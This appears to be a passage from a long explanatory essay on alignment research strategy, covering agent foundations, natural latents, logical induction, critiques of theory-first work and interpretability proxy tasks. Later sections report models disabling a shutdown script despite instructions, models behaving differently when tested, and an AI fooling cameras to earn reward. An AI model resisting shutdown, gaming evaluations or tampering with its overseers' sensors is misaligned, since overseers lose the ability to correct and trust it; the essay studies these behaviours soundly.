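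His own starting point is optimisation, which he describes as steering a system's state into a small part of the range it could occupy. He tests definitions on examples such as a ball rolling down a hill and water staying in a capped bottle. Both end up in a narrow range of states, but neither seems to optimise in the way a person does. A good definition should make the difference clear. Researchers might then be able to tell whether a trained network contains an optimiser. They might also learn whether a powerful optimiser can keep its effects within a chosen area, which would help with the part of Yudkowsky's strawberry task where the AI has to stop.

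### Why someone who accepts the claim might prefer theory

Scientists usually observe something and look for the laws behind it. In *Agent foundations*, Altair says his position with AI is nearly the opposite. People already know the underlying laws, which are the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms developers use, but they don't know what will follow from them, such as what share of AI systems will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Chemists needed experiments because everyday observations fit many different theories of matter, but Altair thinks he has already seen enough agents in his life and needs to understand what he has seen. He calls the resulting work "not really math, not really science", since its subject is real but its methods are almost entirely mathematical.

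His model is Alan Turing, who defined computation in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. The definition doesn't depend on any material or mechanism, so it still applies despite every change of hardware since. A theory of agents that didn't depend on transformers or a particular training method could likewise still apply after a change of architecture. Pope expects such changes to break many interpretability tools, so this would be an advantage. The advantage would be greater after a sudden leap in ability, when developers might have no time to study the new system from scratch.

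Like Yudkowsky, Altair thinks people may get only one chance to get alignment right, which in his view makes theory unusually important. He uses proofs to understand how systems behave, not to show that a particular AI is safe.

But a theory that doesn't depend on a particular architecture can still fail to describe a new system. A theory of agents applies only to systems that are agents in the theory's sense, and someone has to show that a powerful AI will be one. A reader of Altair's essay pointed out that people behave like agents in some ways and not in others, and wanted agent foundations to explain which are which. The reader saw little reason to expect a theory that doesn't describe people or today's AI models to fit the first dangerous AI. The reader also suspected that computation was unusually easy to define. Agency may be more like the many intuitive ideas that nobody has managed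 to formalise neatly.

John Wentworth had a similar exchange in the comments on *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022), his advice on choosing research. He counts "understand agency in general better" among the hard parts of alignment, and tells researchers not to settle for purely behavioural theorems. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's later work fits that description. He thinks most of the value lies in finding the right precise version of a vague idea. A commenter replied that there isn't always a right version, and that researchers can become attached to a neat one that leaves out part of what they wanted to study. Wentworth answered that when no right version exists, the original idea was usually confused. If so, a failed attempt to define agency would still teach researchers something, but it would leave developers without a theory to use.

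### Natural latents

Wentworth's own research on natural abstractions has produced a theorem about minds with different concepts, which is close to what someone who expects a sharp left turn needs. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he describes abstraction as summarising the information about one part of the world that is relevant to distant parts. An astronomer predicting a planet's effect on its neighbours needs to know the planet's mass and position, but not its weather. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that many kinds of mind arrive at roughly the same ones.

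Some evidence supports this. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the possible meanings before they hear the word. Separate neural networks also tend to form similar internal representations, as Liu and colleagues found for values. But two minds can make identical predictions using completely different ideas, so this evidence doesn't guarantee that people could translate an AI's concepts. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know when such translation is guaranteed to be possible.

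A latent variable, or latent for short, is something a mind uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly. In the 2024 post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, Wentworth uses the bias of a die that he rolls 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. A coin makes the numbers simpler. Suppose Alice has a coin that may favour one side, and its bias is the probability that it lands heads. She flips it 1,000 times, and then does the same again. The bias is a natural latent for the two batches if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

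- **Mediation.** The two batches are independent of each other given the latent.
- **Redundancy.** Each batch is almost enough on its own to determine the latent.

If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the batches and Λ is the latent, mediation means that

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ)

and redundancy means that

*H*(Λ | *X*₁) ≤ ε and *H*(Λ | *X*₂) ≤ ε

Here *H* is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the latent after seeing one batch, and ε is a small number. Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about one toss of a fair coin.

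The bias meets the mediation condition exactly. If Alice doesn't know the bias and gets 700 heads in the first batch, she should expect about 700 in the second. If she already knows the bias is 0.7, she should expect about 700 whatever happened in the first batch.

It approximately meets the redundancy condition. The standard error of an estimate from 1,000 flips is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/1000), where *p* is the bias. This is largest for a fair coin, at about 0.016, so either batch alone gives a good estimate of the bias, and the two estimates will usually be very close.

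But Alice can't learn the tenth decimal place of the bias from any batch of flips, so she has to round the bias before either batch can determine it. The more she rounds, the easier the rounded bias is to recover from each batch, but the less it explains. If she knows only that the bias is between 0.6 and 0.7, a first batch with 690 heads should still make her expect more heads in the second. Most interesting natural latents are approximate in this way, so a useful theorem has to allow for some error.

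### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose Bob makes the same predictions about the two batches as Alice, but thinks only about how the weight is spread through the coin, never about its bias. Wentworth and Lorell require Bob's latent to satisfy mediation, which means it must fully explain why the two batches resemble each other. If it does, and Alice's latent is natural, then Bob's latent determines Alice's, so anyone who knew exactly how Bob thought the weight was spread could in principle work out the bias.

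The batches are independent given Bob's latent, so his latent must contain any information they share. That includes the bias, since Alice can recover it from either batch. Bob's latent may also contain things that Alice's leaves out, such as the date on the coin.

When the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up:

*H*(Alice's latent | Bob's latent) ≤ ε(mediation) + 2ε(redundancy)

The first error measures how much of the connection between the batches Bob's latent fails to explain. The second measures the uncertainty in recovering Alice's latent from a single batch, and it counts twice because there are two batches.

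Wentworth and Lorell work through a case in which someone wants to know only whether the first batch had more heads or more tails. If every bias is equally likely at the start, seeing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the answer. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the roughly 6 per cent of possible coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, for which the answer is close to a toss-up. The bias explains the connection between the batches perfectly, so the first error is zero. The theorem then limits the uncertainty of someone who knows the bias to 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Calculating that uncertainty directly gives about 0.04 bits, well below the bound.

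Alice can't get the guarantee with any other kind of latent. Bob might use the whole first batch as his latent. This satisfies mediation, because once he knows the first batch, seeing it again can't tell him anything more about the second. Alice's latent then has to be something that anyone could work out from the first batch alone. Bob could instead use the second batch as his latent, so Alice's latent also has to follow from the second batch alone. These two requirements make up the redundancy condition. If both Alice and Bob use natural latents, each latent determines the other, and they can translate in both directions.

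The same reasoning applies to more ordinary concepts. Temperature is approximately a natural latent for well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium, since a measurement in any region gives nearly the same value, and once the temperature is known, the detailed motions in different regions are almost unrelated. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* suggests something similar for dogs. Two people could each study a different random group of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs, with no dog in both groups, and still form the same concept because they would learn nearly the same general properties.

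In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced an extension of the theory, a proof that whenever a looser kind of natural latent exists, one that may contain random noise, a stricter kind exists too. This would be useful because the looser kind is easier to look for in data. In October Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that a result the proof relied on was wrong. Lorell published a version that works in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, but it uses a different measure of error, and he wasn't sure it was the right one. Wentworth and Lorell announced a new proof about a year after the original claim. The translation theorem doesn't depend on any of these results.

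### From a shared concept to an aimed system

If Alice is a developer and Bob is a highly capable AI, the theorem would show that the AI's thinking contains one of her concepts. She would still need to do much more work to make the AI pursue it.

First, the concept has to be a natural latent, and Wentworth and Lorell say these don't always exist. "Dog" is a good candidate because there are many dogs to learn from. It is much less clear which two sets of observations would each be enough to determine what an AI's operators intend.

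The AI also has to make the same predictions as the developer about the relevant observations. An AI that understood coin-tossing well enough to predict individual flips would no longer agree with Alice about the two batches, so the guarantee would no longer hold. Wentworth and Lorell need agreement about only two parts of the world, so they can choose parts that people already predict well. That may be possible for gases and dogs, but it would be harder for human intentions, which a highly capable AI might predict much better than people do.

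The developer then has to find the concept inside the network. The theorem shows that a translation exists, but doesn't limit how complicated it can be. Even getting from the spread of weight in Bob's coin to its bias takes some difficult physics. Michael Cohen, who commented on Soares's post, thought researchers would also have to understand the formats in which minds store abstractions. He expected a long list of formats, all equally natural. If he is right, two minds could share every important concept and researchers would still have trouble locating any of them.

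Finally, the developer has to connect the concept to the AI's goals. In *The Plan* (2023), Wentworth hopes to understand agency and abstraction well enough to make interpretability work reliably, then look through an AI's concepts for a good target and "Retarget the Search". The last step assumes that the AI has a general procedure for finding ways to achieve a goal, and that developers can replace the goal without disturbing the procedure. This is similar to Soares's condition that the architecture be easy to aim, and the theorem has no bearing on whether it holds.

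Natural latents would be most useful to someone who also had good interpretability tools. They could help researchers decide which concepts to look for in an unfamiliar network, but researchers would still have to inspect the network to check whether those concepts are there.

### Logical induction and the learning-theoretic agenda

Other researchers in the field study how an agent should reason and learn when the world is too complex for it to model fully. Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, whom Soares's institute has supported, have worked on different parts of this problem.

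Logical induction, which Garrabrant, Soares and several colleagues published in 2016, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before there is time to prove or disprove them. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. No real agent does, and an AI would often have to guess what its own code or a successor's would do.

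Garrabrant and his colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in each statement pays one dollar if the statement is true. The prices count as reasonable if no trader with a quickly computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if no fast method can predict a sequence of digits better than chance, the price of "the next digit is 7" must settle at about ten cents, because otherwise a trader could keep profiting from the error.

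They proved that an algorithm can produce such prices, but it is far too slow to use. In 2025 and 2026, logical induction is still a mathematical standard for good reasoning that no practical program meets. Garrabrant has since worked on other things, including factored space models, a theory of how causes at different levels of description fit together. The survey entry *Natural abstractions* lists this theory among recent work related to Wentworth's.

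The goal of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is to find out what people can prove about an agent that learns in a world more complicated than any of its hypotheses. Many existing proofs assume realisability, meaning that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly right. A real AI can't meet that assumption, because it is part of the world it models. In his comment on Soares's post, Cohen said he had constructed an agent that provably won't try to kill everyone and will eventually at least match human intelligence. He acknowledged that his proof assumes realisability and that nobody could run the agent in its current form.

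In Kosoy's approach, infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can describe some parts of the world and leave the rest open. It might state that a machine pays out on every even-numbered day and make no claim about odd-numbered days. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent chooses the action whose worst expected result across the set is best. In 2025 Kosoy and Alexander Appel proved bounds on how much an agent loses while it learns this way, though their upper and lower bounds still don't match. The results so far concern how well such an agent can learn, and developers would need much more theory before they could use these results to align an AI.

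### Soares's doubts

Soares doesn't believe the main hypothesis behind Wentworth's programme. He thinks it very unlikely that abstractions are natural enough for people to find good goals among an AI's concepts. He thinks it slightly more likely, but still very unlikely, that interpretability will succeed well enough for people to understand and aim one of the first highly capable systems. He thinks both approaches deserve a serious effort.

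The theorem doesn't settle this disagreement, because Soares can accept it and still doubt that an alien mind would think in natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give some informal arguments that capable systems will tend to do so. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains the connection between two sets of observations, so a system with limited memory has a reason to use it. It is also the largest summary that can be recovered from either set, which makes it useful to a system that can't rely on any single observation. But a system with plenty of memory might have less need for small summaries.

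Soares is more optimistic about the relevance of Garrabrant's and Kosoy's work. If they succeeded, he would expect to know more about how to aim minds in general, including minds that had gone through a sharp left turn. His main doubt is about time. In 2022, he estimated that research directions like theirs would take about a century at the pace of the previous decade. He also thought that his institute's researchers were working on parts of the problem that were too small, and making progress too slowly, to improve humanity's chances by much.

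The estimate is a guess by someone who knows the work well and says he tried to solve the problem himself for a few years and failed. It assumes that only three to six people keep working at the old pace. A century of their work is 300 to 600 person-years, which fifty people could complete in 6 to 12 years if it divided perfectly. Research of this kind doesn't divide nearly so well, and there is little sign that the field is growing to that size. *Natural abstractions* puts the effort on that agenda at between one and ten full-time researchers, and Soares's institute has since withdrawn from technical research.

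### When the choice would pay

Agent foundations is the right choice only if agency, like computation, has a general theory that people can discover and state precisely. Highly capable AI systems would also have to fit the theory closely enough for its conclusions to apply to them. It would help if these systems became more like ideal agents as they became more capable, but that claim needs its own argument. Researchers would then have to turn the theory into a way of finding and changing an AI's goals.

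All of this has to happen before the system arrives. Altair expects even incremental results to take years, comparing his progress to that of a doctoral student who might have a paper after three years and a substantial body of results after six. The DeepMind interpretability team thinks human-level AI could arrive in two to five years. If it does, a new researcher could contribute parts of a theory, but probably couldn't finish it and put it to use unless others had already done most of the work or AI systems sped it up.

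Wentworth expects to need help from AI if time is short, but in the latest version of his plan, *The Plan* (2025), he intends to stay focused on foundations until very late. He thinks the main limit will be how well people understand the subject, because they will have to tell real progress from plausible nonsense in the AI's output. If he is right, an unfinished theory could still be valuable, since it would leave some people able to judge an AI's proposals for finishing it. He also argues that engineers do best where good theory already exists, because theory narrows what they have to try.

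The case for agent foundations is much weaker for someone who expects capabilities to outrun alignment gradually. Developers who can repair their tools with each new system have less need for a theory that still holds after a sudden jump in capabilities. They could also correct a mistaken theory when it failed to match a new system, but people who expect this kind of feedback have less reason to start with theory.

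A researcher's own abilities matter too. Altair thinks one more person would usually do more good by slowing down AI development than by joining his field. He works on theory anyway because he believes it is what he does best.

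## Telling whether research is making progress when experiments are scarce

Someone who takes up agent foundations may work for years before any experiment could show that they are wrong. Altair told a critic of his essay that he had worked in the field for a little over three years, didn't yet have a theory definite enough to test, and might need a few more years. He may be making steady progress, but a researcher who was completely lost could truthfully say the same, so a funder needs some way to tell the difference.

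### The critics' objection

The critic, who doesn't work in AI safety, relies on a remark by the AI safety researcher Conor Leahy that people are very bad at "long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality". Leahy was talking about philosophy, but the critic thinks the same is true of theoretical work in general.

A longer chain of reasoning is more likely to contain a mistake. Suppose each step of an argument is 90 per cent likely to be right, independently of the others. A ten-step argument is then right only about 35 per cent of the time. Now suppose the researcher can test each step with an experiment that correct steps always pass and wrong steps pass one time in ten. If they redo each step until it passes, the whole argument is right about 90 per cent of the time.

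Writing an argument as mathematics can guarantee that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the assumptions still have to describe the world accurately. One critic thinks that for every simple model that predicts something complicated, a huge number of similar-looking models predict nothing useful, and that only observation can tell them apart. People forget this because they hear about the elegant mathematics that later became useful and never about the rest.

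This objection applies especially to people who accept the strong version of the generalisation claim. They give little weight to good results from today's systems, because they would expect those results even if alignment is going to fail. They expect the decisive evidence to arrive during the sharp left turn, too late to use. So they choose theoretical work that no available result could show to be failing, and that produces no evidence that might change their minds about the claim.

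Altair said in his defence that he can't experiment on powerful agents because none exist. The critic replied that nobody has found a room-temperature superconductor either, yet the scientists looking for one run experiments all the time. Another commenter compared agent foundations to string theory, which physicists struggle to test because its distinctive predictions concern extreme energies. Altair said this misdescribed his work, because he wants a general theory of agency that would make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. The commenter asked him for examples of those predictions.

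Altair also thought the critic had read too much into his remark about experiments. He meant that he has no use for training neural networks at this stage. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, and he plans to look for applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims. So both think theory needs feedback, but they disagree about how long a researcher can safely go without it.

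Another reader defended theory by pointing to its past successes. Einstein's ideas about simultaneity, Turing's machines and Schrödinger's prediction that genes would be stored in an "aperiodic crystal" all began as reasoning, and the reader added that most experiments lead nowhere too. The critic replied that scientists then checked such ideas against observation, corrected some and discarded others. The history therefore gives Altair only limited support. Engineers built working computers within about a decade of Turing's paper, but someone who expects a single attempt at alignment can't wait for an equivalent test.

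How far theory can get without experiments also depends on the subject. In an older discussion, one person imagined early astronomers who insisted that planets must move in circles, and rivals who thought nature was too messy for any simple rule. The circles were wrong, but the people who eventually found the right answer had continued the search for a simple rule. Richard Ngo replied that planetary motion happens to be easy to formalise, whereas people who want to know what makes start-ups succeed do better by trying things. He has since changed his mind, and now thinks people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

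### Notation that runs ahead of the idea

One essay compares agent foundations to continental philosophy, a tradition that includes many modern French thinkers. Its author had studied that tradition at college before moving into alignment research. Agent foundations sometimes reminded the author of Jacques Lacan, a psychoanalyst who described the self and its desires with graphs and algebraic symbols. Readers enjoyed decoding Lacan's notation, but the author thought it imitated the appearance of science without using its methods.

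The author's example from alignment is Andrew Critch's work on boundaries. Critch begins with an employee who does or doesn't keep work separate from home life. Later he defines a boundary using a Markov blanket, a set of variables such that, once you know them, learning about the inside of a system tells you nothing more about the outside, and vice versa. The author liked the idea but doubted that it was precise enough to justify such an exact definition.

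One commenter objected that the essay accuses the field of too little rigour and also of too much formality. The two complaints can both be true if researchers define a vague idea exactly before anyone has shown that it is sound. The author would like theorists to state their assumptions as axioms, which would give critics something definite to attack, though it wouldn't show that the axioms are true.

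Someone who had given a talk on agent foundations in Tokyo suggested a harder test, which is to check the field's theories against existing AI models. The theories are supposed to apply to any agent, and since 2022 researchers have had machines that can at least imitate one. They should be able to find out whether Google's Gemini updates its beliefs like an infra-Bayesian reasoner, or whether Claude finds natural abstractions in Minecraft. The speaker had seen little work of this kind beyond asking the models questions, and thought that if the mathematics doesn't apply, learning why would be just as interesting.

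### The record of deep learning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions". He expected the same of progress in alignment, so he doubted that abstract work on decision theory would help. He was also sceptical of the Alignment Research Center's mathematical research, though he respected its founder, Paul Christiano.

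He didn't think the experimenters were doing well either. The most plausible plan he knew of was to keep improving human feedback and get AI systems to help, but he considered this improvisation and wanted it only as a backup. He preferred research that uses theory to pick a method and experiments to test it. His example was a technique for detecting whether a model is being honest without relying on human judgements, so it might keep working when people can no longer judge the model's answers.

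Deep learning researchers could make progress with hacks because they quickly saw which ones worked. If a change helped a network predict text, the network's error went down. If the strong version of the generalisation claim is true, alignment has no such measure. Aschenbrenner's argument should persuade people who expect capabilities to outrun alignment gradually, but it depends on feedback that people who expect a sharp turn say they won't get.

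### What could count against the claim

A claim is unfalsifiable if no observation could count against it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They write that a reader would expect a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to be full of evidence for its title, but that it isn't. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have an interest in the answer, because critics of their company, Mechanize, say its work will destroy the world.

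Soares had already replied to a version of this charge in 2022, when he said he wouldn't change his mind if language models learned to answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. He argued that although chimpanzees learn from human cues better than squirrels do, this is no reason to think a much cleverer chimpanzee would be more willing than a much cleverer squirrel to give up its hunger drive once it understood evolutionary fitness. He put this on record partly so that he could point to it when people later told him to update his view.

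A better understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could AI systems that pass certain unnamed thresholds without taking the turn. A full superintelligence that hadn't taken the turn would convince him, but too late to affect what he works on.

So the claim is falsifiable, and although the observations that would settle it mostly come late, earlier evidence can still count. Suppose someone gives the claim a 50 per cent chance of being true. They think a new model has a 90 per cent chance of doing well on some alignment test if the claim is true, and a 95 per cent chance if it is false. One good result lowers their confidence only to 48.6 per cent, which fits Soares's view that such results are "not much evidence either way". Ten independent good results would lower it to about 37 per cent. Someone who believes the claim can ignore a long run of successes only if the successes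 were as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, or if they all reflect the same fact.

A believer who is open to correction should look for tests where the two predictions differ widely. If a result had a 20 per cent chance under the claim and an 80 per cent chance otherwise, seeing it once would lower their confidence from 50 to 20 per cent. They could also name the thresholds that Soares left open. For example, they might expect a turn by the time a system can run a research laboratory for a year without supervision, and agree to lower their confidence if a system does this and still accepts being switched off.

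### Alice, Bob and the streetlight

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth accuses most alignment researchers of working on what is easy to study instead of what matters. This is known as the streetlight effect, after an old joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but searches for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

Wentworth explains how this could happen with two invented researchers, Alice and Bob, who have just finished computer science degrees. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, comes to understand why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to AI governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that people can judge their answers more easily. He soon has small results. In Wentworth's view they do nothing to solve the central problem, but Bob and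 his funders believe he is making progress.

A field can shift quickly toward easy problems if researchers with no results to show leave. Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones. Each year, a fifth of those on hard problems and four-fifths of those on easy ones have results to show, and the rest leave. After two years, 4 people are still working on hard problems and 64 on easy ones, regardless of which problems matter more.

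Wentworth thinks AI companies select theories in a similar way. The head of a company meets two safety experts, one whose views rule out racing to build powerful AI and another whose views can be stretched to allow it. The company adopts the second expert's views.

Another character, Carol, changes direction without any pressure from funders. She notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would hide its failures and corrupt the training signal. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she justifies the change, for example by hoping that near-term AI systems will solve the harder version.

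Wentworth assumes in this essay that most of the field is working on the wrong problems, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. He says his account of selection doesn't rule out that the easy problems are the right ones. The story of Alice and Bob is a good reason not to treat visible output as evidence of value, but it doesn't show that Bob's output is worthless.

The streetlight effect can also occur in theoretical work. A theorem is a visible result, so someone who proves a neat one about a toy model may get another grant more easily than someone who discovers that the model describes nothing real. Altair's critic was half-tempted to call theoretical alignment work streetlighting because the mathematics makes it look more rigorous than the evidence justifies.

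Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the skills of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. He says physicists often see how to approach problems that leave others stuck. The same critic suggested that physicists do well partly because they can eventually learn from experiments which theories are right. If so, they would lose much of that advantage in agent foundations, and a separate community would have fewer outsiders to notice its mistakes.

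### Replies to the streetlight argument

Leo Gao agreed that much work on aligning current systems is streetlighting, but accused Wentworth of a "nirvana fallacy", or dismissing real progress because it falls short of a perfect solution. He compared the situation to language research before neural networks took over. The networks turned out to be a big step forward, though many specialists had insisted that they only picked up surface patterns and had made no progress on real understanding. The specialists were partly right, since the networks often failed at basic reasoning, but the more direct approaches to general intelligence did no better.

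Gao added that at least 90 per cent of the papers at a leading machine learning conference do nothing to advance general intelligence, yet the field still moves alarmingly fast. Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is bad, but complained that in alignment the bad work is also the most popular and influential. Gao pointed out that popularity had been a poor guide in capabilities research too, where many academics disliked GPT-2 and hardly anyone noticed an early paper showing how predictably models improve with size.

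Gao's comparison benefits from hindsight, because he chose an approach that worked. He concedes that when GPT-2 appeared, nobody could tell whether it was a step towards general intelligence or just an amusement, and he thinks interpretability is in that position now. Wentworth surprised him by largely agreeing about interpretability, saying it might be on track to handle the core problems if people had about ten times as much time as they seem to have.

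Wentworth judges other work by asking whether it would still be relevant once researchers had solved the rest of the problem and many things had changed as a result. By this standard, he dismissed several of Gao's other suggestions, including research on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. One commenter complained that critics like Wentworth repeat the same general objection without engaging with particular papers, so researchers never learn what to change.

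A later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability", while accepting that the streetlight effect is sometimes a problem. Tractability, or how much progress an extra person can expect to make, is a good reason to choose an easier problem if solving it would reduce the danger at all. But if Wentworth is right that Bob's results do nothing for the central problem, Bob's speed doesn't help. So the reviewer and Wentworth disagree mainly about whether the easier work contributes anything.

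Another reviewer found the essay insightful but thought people could also do great alignment work by following their curiosity and trying to understand the subject, without aiming at a solution from the start.

### Proof

When theorists can't test an idea directly, a proof is their most dependable check, because anyone with the right training can look for mistakes in it. Gillen and Harwood did this with Wentworth and Lorell's extension of the natural latents theory.

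But a correct proof can still mislead people about what matters in practice. Altair's critic mentions algorithms that computer scientists count as efficient but nobody could use. An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, the size of the input. By this definition, an algorithm that takes 10³⁰ × *n* steps is efficient and one that takes 2ⁿ steps isn't, yet the second is faster for every input of up to 106 items. Similarly, a theorem that an agent will eventually behave well may be true even if the agent behaves badly for its first thousand years. A funder can ask what a result implies for a system of realistic size, and which assumptions the researchers expect to remove next.

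### Counterexamples

Researchers can also test their own proposal without an experiment, by trying to think of a case in which it would fail. The Alignment Research Center works this way. In its best-known example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and its developers reward it when a camera shows the diamond in place. An AI that keeps thieves out will earn the reward, but so will one that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The proposal is therefore inadequate, and adding cameras doesn't fix it if the AI can fool them all.

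Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, recommends this kind of exercise above almost anything else. He suggests that newcomers break about five proposals, do something else for a while, then come up with one or two of their own and break those. He advises starting with complete plans for a safe and useful AI, because someone who studies a single component can always assume that another component handles the difficult part.

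When a proposal fails, he wants researchers to draw a broad conclusion from the failure, such as "no plan can work unless it does X", and then try to refute that conclusion too. For example, someone who decides that a chess program is too simple to teach them about minds should consider whether the same is true of everything that isn't much like a mind.

He calls the attitude behind this "true doubt". Researchers have to find the fundamental reason why their favourite idea can't work, and notice when they are hoping it will work because it would bring them funding or collaborators. They should question basic assumptions, such as what a concept is, as early as possible, because a wrong assumption does more damage the longer they hold it. They also have to learn from other people's work without simply accepting its premises.

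Searching for counterexamples gives quick feedback, but only about failures that somebody can imagine. If the same few people invent the proposals and attack them, they are likely to miss the same things in both roles. They may also reject a useful proposal over a case that would never arise. Truly doubting a proposal also depends heavily on researchers judging themselves honestly, which is hard for outsiders to verify.

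Benson-Tilsen thinks experiments and mathematics can both draw researchers toward what is easy to study instead of what matters. He says researchers who discuss only "nice, empirical, mathematical things" will avoid the size and strangeness of minds, which he considers a main reason alignment is hard. In the comments he compares the field to ancient Greeks trying to reach the moon. He likens most current alignment research to drawing better sketches of the moon, interpretability to learning to grind stone, which might lead to telescopes, and agent foundations to doing mathematics that might eventually lead to calculus. He doesn't know what would get the Greeks there within a century. He tried to solve alignment for about a decade, and says he offers his advice without evidence.

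### Predictions about current models

A theory of ideal agents or reasoning may have consequences for systems that already exist. One example is Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which agent foundations researchers often use as a standard. Its ideal predictor considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives an ℓ-bit program a weight of 2^(−ℓ). If a 20-bit program and a 35-bit program both fit the data, the shorter one counts 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times as much. No computer can carry out the full calculation.

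One researcher predicted that language models would approximate Solomonoff's ideal predictor reasonably well without special training, and reports that they do. In 2025 Peter Bloem found that a network predicted text better after first training on a task similar to Solomonoff's. This suggests that the ideal theory has some connection to how real networks learn, although the researcher who made the prediction calls the evidence very loose.

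Researchers risk giving a theory credit for predicting a result that people would have expected anyway. Someone who had never heard of Solomonoff might also guess that practice at finding patterns would help a network predict text. The result would be stronger evidence for the theory if a rival theory had predicted something else.

A theorist can also explain away a failed prediction. Altair's critic tested the natural abstraction hypothesis against human history. People with much the same brains as ours had existed for about 200,000 years by 1600, yet nobody had a correct formal concept of temperature, pressure or entropy, which are supposedly natural concepts. A defender could reply that minds form the same concepts only once they have made the relevant observations. That is reasonable, but the defender should say in advance which observations are enough, because otherwise no result could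 count against the hypothesis.

### Proxy tasks

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind has published a detailed procedure for avoiding self-deception. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that a project should:

1. **Start from a long-term goal.** The team calls this a "North Star". One example is to stop future models from behaving differently when they are being tested.
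2. **Find a measurable task on today's models.** Researchers could take a model that behaves better when it recognises a test, and try to suppress that effect.
3. **Set a time limit.** The team aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising, and would extend the limit only once.
4. **Try the simplest method first.** Researchers read the model's written reasoning or change its instructions before they build anything complicated.

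A proxy task is good enough if succeeding at it would make the researchers think they were closer to the goal. Researchers who prefer to explore can start without a task, but they should stop every few days to ask what they have found, and look for a task when they finish exploring. The task can be as simple as predicting what will happen when they change something in the model.

The team used the procedure to find out why models sometimes resist being shut down. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of mathematics problems when it learned that the computer would shut it down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked not to. The team didn't need tools for looking inside the network. They read the model's reasoning and found that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always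 complied. This explanation doesn't cover every model. Another organisation, Palisade, found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.

The team warns that researchers who try too hard to succeed at a proxy task can lose sight of the goal. This is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. For example, a lie detector might get an excellent score by catching models that write "I should lie now" but miss any model that deceives more carefully.

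A simple model gives an idea of how large the effect can be. Suppose a method's score *S* is its real usefulness *V* plus an error *E* that comes from quirks of the task. If *V* and *E* are independent and normally distributed around zero, then

expected *V* given *S* = *S* × var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*E*))

where var is the variance, a measure of how much each quantity differs between methods. If quirks and usefulness vary equally, only half of the winning method's lead over the average is real. If the quirks have three times the variance, only a quarter is. This happens even if researchers merely pick the best of several finished methods, and designing a method around the quirks can make it worse.

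To guard against this, the team tells researchers to keep asking how progress on the task could fail to bring progress toward the goal, to test on different data, and to change the task when it stops being useful. It also tells them to check for side effects, although it doubts that steering itself made Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehave.

### Critics of the proxy-task procedure

Ngo objected that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, let alone within ten years. Rohin Shah replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that many people think such improvements can substantially reduce the risk from AI. Nanda's team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and wants some people to do it. But the team expects researchers to do too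 much of it anyway, because they enjoy it.

Some successful researchers don't work this way. Jack Lindsey, who leads a small interpretability team at Anthropic, finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not much help along the way. His team's work on Sonnet 4.5 began when they wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. Another of his projects ran for a month or two without a clear goal before the researchers found a pattern in the network associated with the "assistant" character that chatbots play. Nanda's team thinks Lindsey's group can work this way because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models.

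Another critic thinks the procedure could gradually eliminate research that aims at understanding. Studying a network's internals takes extra effort, but under this procedure the results have to compete with those of simple methods that don't use the internals. Projects that explain something without improving a measurable outcome don't survive. The critic's example is a tool that uses one language model to describe another's internal activity in words. It may be useful for monitoring, but its developers admit that it can describe things that aren't there, and that they can't tell which part of the activity led to a given description.

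This criticism is less damaging if teams count accurate predictions as success, which Nanda's team allows. It matters most to people who expect a sharp turn, because they need explanations that will still hold beyond today's tasks.

### How an outsider could recognise a stalled agenda

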